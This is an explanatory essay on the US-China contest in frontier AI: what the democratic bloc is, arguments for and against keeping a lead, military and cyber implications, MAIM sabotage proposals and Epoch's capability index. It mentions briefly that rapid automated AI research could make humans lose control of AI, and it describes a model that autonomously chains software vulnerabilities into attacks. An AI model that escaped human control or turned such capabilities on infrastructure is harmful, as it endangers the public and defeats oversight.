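# Can democracies stay ahead in AI, and must they keep watching rivals once they lead?

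## What the democratic bloc is and what it would mean to lead

Since about 2021, a growing number of American officials, AI companies and policy analysts have argued that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian states, above all China, in artificial intelligence. Some are concerned about military power, some about trade, and some about the use of AI for surveillance and repression. Many believe that only a country with a lead has time to be careful with a dangerous technology. Critics reply that pursuing a lead makes the danger worse. Part of their disagreement arises because both camps use "lead", "race" and "win" loosely.

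### Frontier models, compute and open weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single one can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Because the label is relative, a frontier model may be ordinary a year later.

Developers train such a model by running a program that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or "weights", until the model performs well. This takes compute, which means chips, data centres and the power to run them. Compute matters so much because performance improves predictably as developers add computing power and data, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, counts over a decade of evidence for this pattern. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy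 paper on competition with China, attributes most past gains in capability to the use of more compute. Developers also need chips to serve the finished model to users, and researchers need them for experiments to find better methods, so a chip shortage hampers a country at every stage.

Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) argues for such open-weight models because start-ups need not depend on a supplier, firms can keep sensitive data in house, and a widely used open model may become a global standard, which gives it "geostrategic value". But Anthropic points out that anyone who downloads a model can also remove its safeguards. Publishing a model gives its capabilities to rivals as well as allies, so it directly affects how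 long a lead lasts. Chinese developers have published many of their models, though Anthropic observes that they now seem to be withholding their best ones.

### Who belongs to the bloc

The democratic bloc is the United States together with the allied democracies that build frontier AI or make the chips and machines it needs. It has no charter or membership list. American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the leading models, and Nvidia and AMD design chips for them. These firms rely heavily on foreign suppliers. ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips, Samsung in South Korea makes memory, and Japanese firms supply equipment and materials. Britain contributes a government institute that tests frontier models.

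Definitions of the bloc differ. *Agile Alliances*, a report by Imbrie and Fedasiuk for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), matches allies to tasks. It lists Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Israel, Singapore and the Netherlands for "hardware chokepoints", the places in the chip supply chain where a few firms hold technology that nobody else has. For norms and testing standards, it lists Canada, Britain, Ireland, Australia, Singapore and Japan. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, gave a list based more on diplomacy in the ChinaTalk interview *Jake Sullivan*. He named the core allies as the G7 plus India, South Korea and Australia. His list omits Taiwan and the Netherlands, without which nobody could currently make the best chips.

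The word "democratic" is also loose. The think tank CNAS (2025) noted that President Trump has announced major AI deals with Gulf states, which are monarchies. Amodei would start the coalition with like-minded democracies, then admit less naturally aligned countries if they meet its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression.

The allies also don't agree on the terms. In an early survey of more than a dozen allied and partner countries, CSET found that 80 percent of officials said their country considered the United States a reliable partner on AI. Relations have since been rougher. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 proposed worldwide rules on access to compute and, according to CNAS, provoked a backlash among allies. Trump rescinded it, but Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) objects to his replacement,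 arguing that Washington now regards the rest of the world as a market to tie into American hardware, models and standards. Some inequality is probably unavoidable when one member trains nearly all the leading models and the others mostly supply parts or buy the product. But that inequality makes "the bloc leads" and "the United States leads" different claims, and an ally may care about the difference.

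China is the bloc's main rival. Imbrie and Fedasiuk described both China and Russia as authoritarian challengers, whereas Anthropic concentrates on China because it is the only country besides the United States with well-funded laboratories and highly talented researchers pursuing frontier AI. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Alibaba and ByteDance. Huawei designs the chips that China hopes will replace Nvidia's.

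### How the idea took shape

The first full official statement was the *Final Report* (2021) of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up. The commissioners found no historical parallel that fitted, and wrote that competition in AI was "not like the space race to the moon". According to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021), they wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in semiconductor manufacturing and to double research spending each year until it reached $32 billion. (A generation is one step in the miniaturisation of circuits, and has usually taken the industry two or three years.) Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief who chaired the Commission, said one reason to focus on chips was that a government can control exports of hardware far more easily than those of algorithms,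 which in his view inevitably cross borders.

Eighteen months later the US government dropped the idea of a fixed margin. Export controls are laws that forbid or license the sale of listed goods to certain countries. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, described the old approach to them as a "sliding scale", on which America needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For foundational technologies he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". His examples were advanced logic and memory chips, and he spoke two months before ChatGPT appeared, though people often quote the line as a policy on AI.

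In 2024 the argument moved from chips to the models themselves. That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published a book-length manuscript, *Situational Awareness*. In its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage. He compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, when a technological lead of 20 to 30 years let the American-led coalition destroy a large, dug-in Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours, with 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. If AI researchers compress decades of military progress into a few years, a lead of one to three years in AI would be equivalent to the coalition's. The conclusion depends almost entirely on whether that compression happens. Aschenbrenner also credited better algorithms with at least half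 of AI progress, a larger share than Anthropic seems to allow, and so he feared theft from American laboratories at least as much as Chinese chipmaking. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, noted that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund built on the same thesis.

Amodei proposed a more measured version that October. His "entente" was a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply chain, build quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The aim was "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)". The physicist Max Tegmark quoted the passage in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) and rejected it, arguing that only machines would win an AI race between America and China.

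Official language, by contrast, became more ambitious. The White House opened its plan of July 2025 with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and wrote that America must win "just like we won the space race", a comparison the Commission had refused to make. A White House order from the same month, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), made worldwide adoption of American AI part of the goal. The government's web page for *America's AI Action Plan* adds the aim of turning the present advantage into "an enduring global alliance".

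In May 2026 Anthropic thought the United States and its allies might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the gaps in their export controls and stopped Chinese firms from training models on the outputs of American ones (known as distillation). Anthropic would gain commercially from both measures, which is a reason to check its figures but not to dismiss them. A month later Amodei repeated the case for a coalition in stronger terms, suggesting that a nation three years behind in AI might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He also criticised the habit of seeing AI as an instrument of trade policy, which is in some tension with the White House's export drive and, to a lesser degree, with Anthropic's support for it.

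By then the idea had become common in American economic diplomacy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York in June 2026 that China getting ahead was the biggest risk in AI, a greater one than safety or lost jobs. He said China was willing to talk about AI only because America was ahead, "so we have to stay ahead" (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, weeks before a planned meeting of the two countries' leaders, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

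### Three aims that writers run together

The most modest aim is that no authoritarian state should have better AI than the democracies. Parity would satisfy it, and so would a lead of one week. Bessent's "biggest risk" relates to this aim, as do most warnings about what the Chinese government might do with superior AI. Taken alone, these warnings don't support a more demanding aim.

Staying ahead by a margin is a stronger requirement and needs a further argument, because a margin is worth pursuing only if the leader can use the time. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of about two years so that the leader could, for instance, stop for six months at a critical moment to check that its systems were safe. He thought nobody would dare to pause with a lead of only two months. Anthropic wants "breathing room" in which democracies can set rules for the technology. For this aim, both the size of the lead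 and the way it is measured matter. Analysts usually state a lead as a lag, meaning how many months ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. This is different from catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present position. A follower that copies well might close a twelve-month lag in six months, while one without enough chips might take three years.

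Dominance is the third aim, and it has at least two senses. The White House plan describes a largely commercial dominance, in which whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Aschenbrenner's chapter describes a military dominance, in which the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them. Writers on AI call this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that one side is strong enough to impose its will on all others. A country could achieve commercial dominance without being close to military dominance.

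Bessent moved from the first aim to the second within a few sentences, and Aschenbrenner covers all three in a single chapter. The shift is easy to miss because each aim sounds like a stronger version of the last. But someone who fears a Chinese lead can oppose an American bid for dominance without contradiction, if only because a rival that expects to be dominated has more reason to take risks. Evidence that the bloc is ahead today also does not show that its lead is long enough to use.

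### Four fronts and no finish line

A country can also be ahead in one respect and behind in another. Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts:

- intelligence: which countries develop the most capable models;
- domestic adoption: which countries put AI to use most effectively in business and government;
- global distribution: whose chips, models and services the world economy runs on;
- resilience: which countries stay politically stable through the economic upheaval.

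Anthropic ranks intelligence first because better models also help win users at home and abroad, but it concedes that intelligence may not be enough. In the worse of its two scenarios for 2028, Chinese models are still a few months behind, yet the balance of power shifts in China's favour because it has built AI into its economy and armed forces faster and sells cheap, adequate systems across poorer countries. The White House had come to a similar view of the domestic front, judging that the bottleneck was slow adoption by large organisations rather than a lack of good models. Resilience is the least developed of the four fronts, and Anthropic says only that it is important.

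In the same passage, the company warns that the word "race" can give "the false impression that there is a finish line", and instead describes a continuing contest for advantage. This seems right for adoption and distribution, where customers can change suppliers and a slow government can catch up, but it is less certain for intelligence. Aschenbrenner expects something like a finish, when it becomes clear that America "will decisively win" and it offers China a settlement. He could be right only if a lead in AI reinforces itself until no follower can recover. Anthropic comes close to saying this when it predicts that AI will help build its own successors and that an advantage in compute will compound.

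If no such moment arrives, the bloc would have to hold its lead year after year, and much then depends on whether it can. The other question is whether a leader can stop watching its rivals. The White House's plan for victory calls for collecting and distributing intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, and for regularly comparing how fast American, competing and hostile security services are adopting AI. The White House evidently expected to keep watching. It is harder to settle whether a larger lead would ever allow it to stop.

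## Should democracies stop authoritarian states from taking the lead?

Before asking how long a lead can last, it is worth asking whether anyone should want one. Supporters have to show that an authoritarian lead would do serious harm, and that preventing it would do less. They seldom write the argument out in full. Assembled from what Anthropic and Amodei have published, it goes roughly as follows:

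1. Frontier AI will soon give governments far more power over their own citizens and over other countries.
2. A government with the best models will have appreciably more of this power than one whose models are some months behind.
3. An authoritarian government would use the power worse than a democratic one.
4. Democracies can keep the lead without bringing on a war, or a despotism of their own.
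5. Therefore democracies should stop authoritarian states from taking the lead.

This conclusion requires only that no authoritarian state get ahead. Few critics deny that AI will make governments more powerful. Critics mostly dispute whether a lead of a few months matters and what trying to stay ahead would provoke.

### Repression without enforcers

Dictators have always depended on other people to watch, arrest and shoot, and those people sometimes refuse. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides, and Nicolae Ceaușescu fled the capital the same day. Anthropic argues that AI may remove this dependence by letting a regime automate repression. Its example is Xinjiang, in western China, where state security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric records and surveillance of communications on a scale that human officers alone could not manage. Anthropic expects frontier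 models to make such systems cheaper and more thorough. It adds that China has exported the technology, helping autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent.

AI could plausibly strengthen repression, but that depends more on having the technology than on leading in it. China built its surveillance system in Xinjiang without frontier models. A security ministry doesn't need the world's best AI to read its citizens' messages, and an American lead of twelve months would delay each improvement by about a year at most. Withholding chips might do more, since constant surveillance of a large population takes a great deal of compute. The risk of repression is therefore a stronger argument for export controls than for keeping a lead.

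In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, disputes the wider claim. He has covered surveillance in China for years and shares the concern, but he thinks it "a big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression around the world. He quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who recall that American officials once expected the internet to spread democracy. They think people who expect Chinese infrastructure to spread autocracy are making the same mistake in reverse, because imported tools are unlikely to increase repression under governments that have not already chosen it.

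But many governments have already chosen it, and those are the ones Anthropic has in mind. Ding's objection is effective against the fear that Chinese software will convert the world to autocracy, but much weaker against the simpler worry that existing autocrats will become harder to remove.

### From better models to military power

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that Chinese projects with a lead would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Anthropic had already written that the Chinese army was buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that a regime with a new capability in targeting or swarming could field it "in weeks, not years".

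Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, thinks this argument skips several steps. In *The Race to What?* (2026) he accepts that the United States cannot stop developing AI while China continues, but he asks what the leader would be leading in. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematical problems while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He thinks an advantage matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. He would consider it serious if China could attack American weapons and infrastructure through their software and American systems could neither detect the attack nor recover from it, but not if China only ranked higher on a leaderboard. He also points out that a drone needs minerals, components, factories, engineers and a supply line, which a better model does not provide.

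Ding also objects on historical grounds. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he examines more than ten general-purpose technologies, inventions like electricity that eventually change most industries, and finds that all were adopted slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and it did so more through communications, transport and logistics than through conspicuous new weapons. Anthropic's evidence for "weeks" comes from the war in Ukraine, where engineers now develop and test new equipment that quickly. Ding replies that commentators have exaggerated the part AI plays in the drones used there. Both may be partly right, because a unit that already flies drones can install new software in a week, but reorganising an army around drones takes longer.

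Officials and contractors who work with armed forces tend to agree with Ding about the pace. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security site, a lead of three to seven months is almost meaningless militarily because forces take years to absorb AI. Most military AI also needs an internet connection, which an enemy would quickly cut. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official quoted in the same article, expects that once models are "good enough", the advantage will shift to whoever has better operational data, faster deployment and closer integration with command systems. If Estes is right, the lead in models is real, but democracies should worry about these other factors instead.

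Anthropic fears that China would win on AI adoption even with slightly weaker models. Ding thinks this is backwards. He has written for years about China's "diffusion deficit", his term for how slowly technology spreads there beyond a few leading firms. China has large cloud-computing companies, yet its businesses use the cloud at about half the American rate. He also believes the US military probably leads the world in adopting cloud services from private firms. But cloud computing is an imperfect guide to AI, and America's own record on AI adoption is mediocre. The Cipher Brief cites Stanford University's *AI Index*, which ranked the United States 24th, with 28 percent adoption, against 61 percent in Singapore.

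The best answer to Bauschard and Ding is that AI might change the things they treat as fixed. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that AI would solve robotics and that robots would then build more robot factories. The leading country's economy might grow by tens of percent a year and leave the others far behind within a decade at most. It could then win by quantity alone, with millions of missile interceptors, in addition to having better designs and superhuman hacking. Parrack (2026) made a related but less dramatic argument in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* He argued that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, because a country can turn compute into AI workers for its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces. He thought a few months' lead in research matters less than the number of capable systems a country can run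 at once.

A reader of Ding's newsletter who admired the book made the same complaint, calling it "an analytical mistake" to give automated AI research so little attention. Ding had discussed one early example, in which three engineers at OpenAI built a software product without writing any of the code themselves. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop", and their job changed from programming to designing environments and feedback for AI agents. Ding reasons that if three people had to adjust that much, a whole economy or army will need far longer. But the example shows how much people had to adjust to one generation of AI, and a later generation might do more of the adjusting itself. His history is a good guide as long as people and institutions remain the slowest part of adopting AI.

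The sensible policy also depends on how soon AI affects national power. Ding argues that if it takes ten years or more, the long-term drawbacks of export controls become more important, because China has time to build its own advanced chip industry and supply chains that later controls cannot reach. If it takes two years, these drawbacks hardly matter. He accuses Anthropic of assuming the short timetable and then offering only two futures, democratic leadership or authoritarian leadership. Technology does not divide so neatly between countries, since the American start-up Perplexity has offered its subscribers a model from China's Moonshot AI. Ding does not describe other futures, but America might, for example, lead in models while China leads in factories, or both might have comparable systems and deter each other.

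### First use of a dangerous capability

The case for even a short lead is strongest in cybersecurity. Whoever first finds a flaw in widely used software can either repair it or use it in attacks until somebody else repairs it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities by itself and combine them into an attack. According to Anthropic, the model helped the developers of Mozilla's Firefox browser fix more security bugs in a single month than in all of 2025. A Chinese security analyst compared the model to "a fully automatic Gatling gun". Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had first access to it and could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure.

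A lead of a few months can matter in cyber capability, even if armies take years to change. In an interview for Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra said that six to nine months of superior cyber capability "really matters" for national security. The advantage is temporary, because defenders fix known flaws and rivals eventually build their own version. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to be first with each new dangerous capability.

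Ding grants that the claim has "some validity", since Chinese regulations may require AI companies to report vulnerabilities to the state. But he cites a study that found it unclear whom the rules cover and doubtful that the responsible ministry could process so many reports. Chinese researchers still disclose flaws to the software's makers. And Ding isn't convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders. He notes that Mozilla's experience also showed that many of its systems were already fairly well protected.

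Chinese commentators object less to the idea that governments will exploit powerful AI than to the portrayal of China as the threat. In *谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？* ("Who is the real 'supervillain' of global AI?"), published by the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, Hu Dingkun (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that America's National Security Agency was working with Anthropic to use Mythos for cyberattacks. In August, Suo (2026) interviewed Wang Yiwei of Renmin University about American fears of a Chinese Mythos for *美前国防官员撰文炒作“中国AI威胁”* ("Former US defence official hypes 'China AI threat'"). Wang called these fears a case of a thief crying "stop thief", because the US military had used AI models in its war with Iran. If the report about the agency is accurate, it supports Anthropic's belief that a government that gets such a model first will exploit it, and shows that democratic governments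 are tempted to do so too.

### Would a small lead be decisive?

The deeper fear is that an authoritarian state will gain a permanent advantage, not just a temporary one. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage, sufficient for "complete world domination". Many writers expect it to come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. Waller, in *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate*, drew the most demanding conclusion, that even parity would be too dangerous: "We can afford no peer competitor in AI".

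In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that AI might eventually give a country a decisive advantage, but they ask how large a lead that would take. Suppose AI develops through numbered levels of capability. People who favour racing seem to imagine that some level defeats every level below it, including the one just before. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find it at least as plausible that no single step is decisive. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

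In that case only a very large lead would be enough, and the paper gives several reasons why such a lead is hard to open. Each advance at the frontier may cost more than the last, while followers can distil the leader's models. Spies can steal a model's weights, and the paper puts AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five keeps out the most capable states. A rival that feared permanent defeat could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

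Automated AI research could turn a small lead into a large one within months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that such rapid progress would also make humans more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no government would have the advantage. This makes a large lead less attractive, but it doesn't show that no state could gain one. They admit that none of their considerations is conclusive.

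They also use a simple game to ask whether racing is in a country's own interest. Two countries each decide whether to race or hold back. The numbers below show how much one country values each outcome, and only their order matters.

| Outcome | As supporters of racing see it | After counting the risk of catastrophe | After also doubting a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
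| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the supporters' numbers, the race is a prisoner's dilemma: a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from the final set of numbers that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but a country that races still never does worse than if it had held back. It gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. A government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore still race. The case for restraint needs a further premise, such as that restraint makes the rival less likely to race, which the two philosophers believe, or that a mutual race would be worse than losing, which they leave open.

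Supporters of a democratic lead rarely mention that the doubts about a decisive advantage apply to both sides. If a six-month lead would not let America dominate China, it would not let China dominate America either. An authoritarian lead of that size would be dangerous in the way that Mythos was, through particular capabilities at particular times. It would not end democratic independence, and the prospect of one gives little support to Waller's demand that nobody else come close.

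### Who writes the rules

Anthropic also believes that the political system in which the most advanced AI appears will shape the rules for its use. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, provides some evidence against this. He analysed 1,041 policy documents from major international bodies, including the UN, NATO, ASEAN (the association of South-East Asian states) and the African Union. He found that they were converging on the same priorities, such as accountability and data protection, through different methods, rather than splitting between an American and a Chinese approach as he had expected. ASEAN wants officials to tell citizens when AI affects a decision about them, while the African Union wants explanations that make sense within local culture. Neither organisation leads in AI, but Turbov credits ASEAN with more influence than its technology would suggest, because it hosts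 talks that include America, China and India.

But documents like these mostly cover how institutions should use AI, and they don't determine who can obtain a frontier model. Hu Dingkun reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed two Anthropic models under export control and temporarily barred all foreign institutions and citizens from using them. The US could do this only because the models were American. This is good evidence for Anthropic's claim that whoever leads in AI makes the rules, but it can't have reassured US allies, whose citizens were also barred.

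Countries outside the bloc have a stronger complaint. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) welcomes Amodei's call for binding regulation but objects to having a closed group of states run it. An engineered virus would not stop at the coalition's borders, and developing countries with weak hospitals and poor cyber defences may suffer most. Yet Amodei mentions them only once in his June essay, as recipients of benefits. Ryan argues that a closed coalition cannot verify what outsiders build and will lack legitimacy because outsiders had no part in writing its rules. He prefers the model of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends.

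The nuclear treaty supports Ryan's argument less than it seems to. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted it together when they were far more powerful than other countries, and it allowed five countries to keep weapons that it denied to everyone else. A defender of the coalition could reasonably say that broad institutions come after a lead, and that Amodei wants to widen the coalition's membership over time. Ryan also admits that verification can fail, as it did in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention after a decade of work.

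The excluded states have alternatives. Suo reports that on 16 July 2026, 29 countries from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Hu Dingkun contrasts America's restricted models with Chinese open-weight ones, which he says are available to every country on equal terms and popular with African developers. He is writing for a state newspaper and doesn't mention Xinjiang. Still, a government that cannot get an American model has good reason to care more about access than about which supplier is democratic.

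### Power in democratic hands

Anthropic's point about enforcers applies to elected leaders too. A president who wants to stay in office illegally also needs soldiers, police and officials to obey. If AI can replace them, this danger exists in any country that has the AI, and a democratic lead would put the most powerful AI in a democracy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list among the catastrophic risks of AGI that an owner who wants to rule could use a system that does exactly what they want. Making the AI obedient does not remove this risk, because a usurper needs an AI that obeys.

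In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The Cipher Brief reports that later talks broke down when the company refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a power it had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and the company sued. This can be read as a warning, because an elected government punished a firm for insisting on limits to the government's surveillance of its own citizens. But the firm was also able to refuse and go to court, which is what supporters of a democratic lead in AI mean by the advantages of democracy. Still, it is uncomfortable that the limits depended on one company's terms of business.

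It is also not obvious that the company should have the power instead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he notes that Anthropic was winning that competition, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. He doesn't want the industry to regulate itself or Amodei to hold so much power. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026) goes further and argues that technology companies use the contest with China to avoid democratic control at home.

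Some Chinese critics say much the same. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, argued that when people believe AI will decide the fate of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". He said this raises the company's valuation and makes it harder for newcomers to compete. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Chinese open-source models threaten Anthropic's business.

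The best reply to these objections is that supporters need only show that democracies would abuse the power less than the Chinese Communist Party, which has no independent courts or contested elections to restrain it. On present evidence, that is hard to dispute. But the comparison holds only if the leading country is still a democracy after it acquires the power. Anyone who relies on it therefore has a reason to want strong legal limits on what the leading government and its companies may do with AI, and to resist the suggestion that such limits are optional during a race.

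### Does seeking a lead provoke the conflict?

In international relations, a security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, so that the other responds and both end up in more danger. AI could produce a severe one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how it might undermine nuclear deterrence, which works because each side could still strike back after an attack. AI-assisted intelligence might locate a rival's submarines and missiles, and fast autonomous weapons might disable its command systems. The rival might put its forces on hair-trigger alert even if it only suspected that its opponent was close to being able to do this.

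Amodei has argued that an even race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. If America and China are "neck and neck at every stage", he told ChinaTalk, both will find it rational to keep pushing the technology forward. Bauschard fears instead that China would see an overwhelming American lead as "a closing window". Both may be right at different times, because a country that expects to fall behind for good has a reason to act before it does. By this logic, a lead is most dangerous when the follower expects it to become permanent. Amodei predicted in September that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", when he thinks AI will matter most to geopolitics. Chinese leaders who believed him might conclude that waiting would be a mistake.

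Most people expect such a decision to concern Taiwan, because TSMC makes the best American-designed chips there. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay against the export controls, warns that if Beijing believed American companies were nearing AGI, it might take action against the island that it "would not otherwise have considered". Bauschard cites a similar warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine. Neither provides evidence that Chinese leaders are thinking this way, and the Cairo essay expresses doubt that they have thought the matter through. China's visible actions have been milder. It restricted exports of critical minerals and rare earths in retaliation for American controls, and it steered its technology companies away from Nvidia chips that Washington had cleared for sale, so that they would buy Chinese ones. This fits a security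 dilemma, though both sides have so far limited themselves to trade measures.

Some strategists would rather use the threat of attack to keep the peace. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain the proposal, no state would try to build superintelligence because each would expect its rivals to wreck the project, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattack and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider this cheaper and more reliable than a race.

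Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have some sympathy for the idea, since it might buy time for safety research, but they doubt it would remain stable. Better algorithms and chips would keep appearing even if nobody dared to build a giant data centre, and eventually a smaller, better hidden one would be enough. Frontier projects might also use AI to fix their own security flaws until hacking no longer worked, leaving missiles as the only way to stop them. A government might fire at the wrong building because it misjudged where its rival was training a model. The threat also restrains only those who know about it and believe it, and in Cold War terms there is always somebody "who doesn't get the word". But they note that an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear escalation, and they cannot say which is riskier.

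Talk of strikes has already prompted a call for countermeasures in China. In September 2026 Hu Xijin, the former editor of the *Global Times*, wrote about a new report from CNAS, a Washington think tank. By his account, its lead drafter, the former White House official Jacob Stokes, wanted the United States to consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if China seemed likely to reach AGI first. In *美方是真急了，拿出要在AI领域“拼命”的那股邪劲* ("The Americans are truly desperate"), Hu Xijin (2026) accepted that a think tank does not speak for the government, but he took the report as a sign of what the American elite was prepared to do. He urged China to prepare countermeasures against the most extreme American actions while continuing to talk.

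The official response to Amodei's September essay was more restrained and made no threat. On 14 September, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" served nobody's interest, and called for "open and inclusive" AI development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The state press was harsher. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes an editorial that described the essay as a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China. Two days later, Qi (2026) reported in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* that Chinese experts believed Americans who wanted to slow AI and Americans who refused to were both trying to contain China.

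Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, made the most substantial Chinese criticism in the *Global Times*. He pointed out that Amodei admits slowing AI worldwide will need China's cooperation, yet proposes in the same essay to hold China back. Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) confirms that Amodei wrote both. The two positions are not contradictory, since states do bargain with rivals they are trying to outdo. Beall (2025) told Congress that America should out-compete China commercially and militarily, but that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived", and he was open to a narrow agreement with Beijing if both sides could verify it. His position is compatible with refusing to let an authoritarian state get ahead. It is much harder to reconcile with President Trump's remark, the day after Amodei's essay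 appeared, that "whoever wins AI, wins", because a government that expects to lose everything has little reason to sign an agreement.

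## How far ahead the democracies are, and how the gap is measured

Experts disagree widely about how long the bloc's lead is. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead*, which relied mainly on users' votes. Within a week, the American and British governments' testing institutes reported, mainly from simulated cyberattacks, that K3 was well below the best American models at hacking.

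Nearly all the published estimates compare American models with Chinese ones, so they measure America's lead more than that of the democracies as a group. The research group Epoch AI scores Mistral Medium 3, a French model released in May 2025, at about 135 on its capability scale, and China's DeepSeek-R1, released that January, at 139. Apart from Google DeepMind's models, which Epoch counts as both British and American, models from the other democracies seem to have been behind China's.

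### Epoch's index and the lag in months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score models. No single benchmark covers everything, and the easy ones stop being useful once every good model gets nearly full marks. Epoch therefore combines more than 50 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses item response theory, a method from school exam design that lets examiners rank pupils who sat different papers by estimating each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together. Epoch treats models as the pupils and benchmarks as the questions. For each benchmark, it estimates a difficulty (the capability a model needs to score 50 percent) and a slope (how sharply scores rise with capability). It gives each model the capability score that best predicts all its results.

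The units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150. The pace is what matters, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

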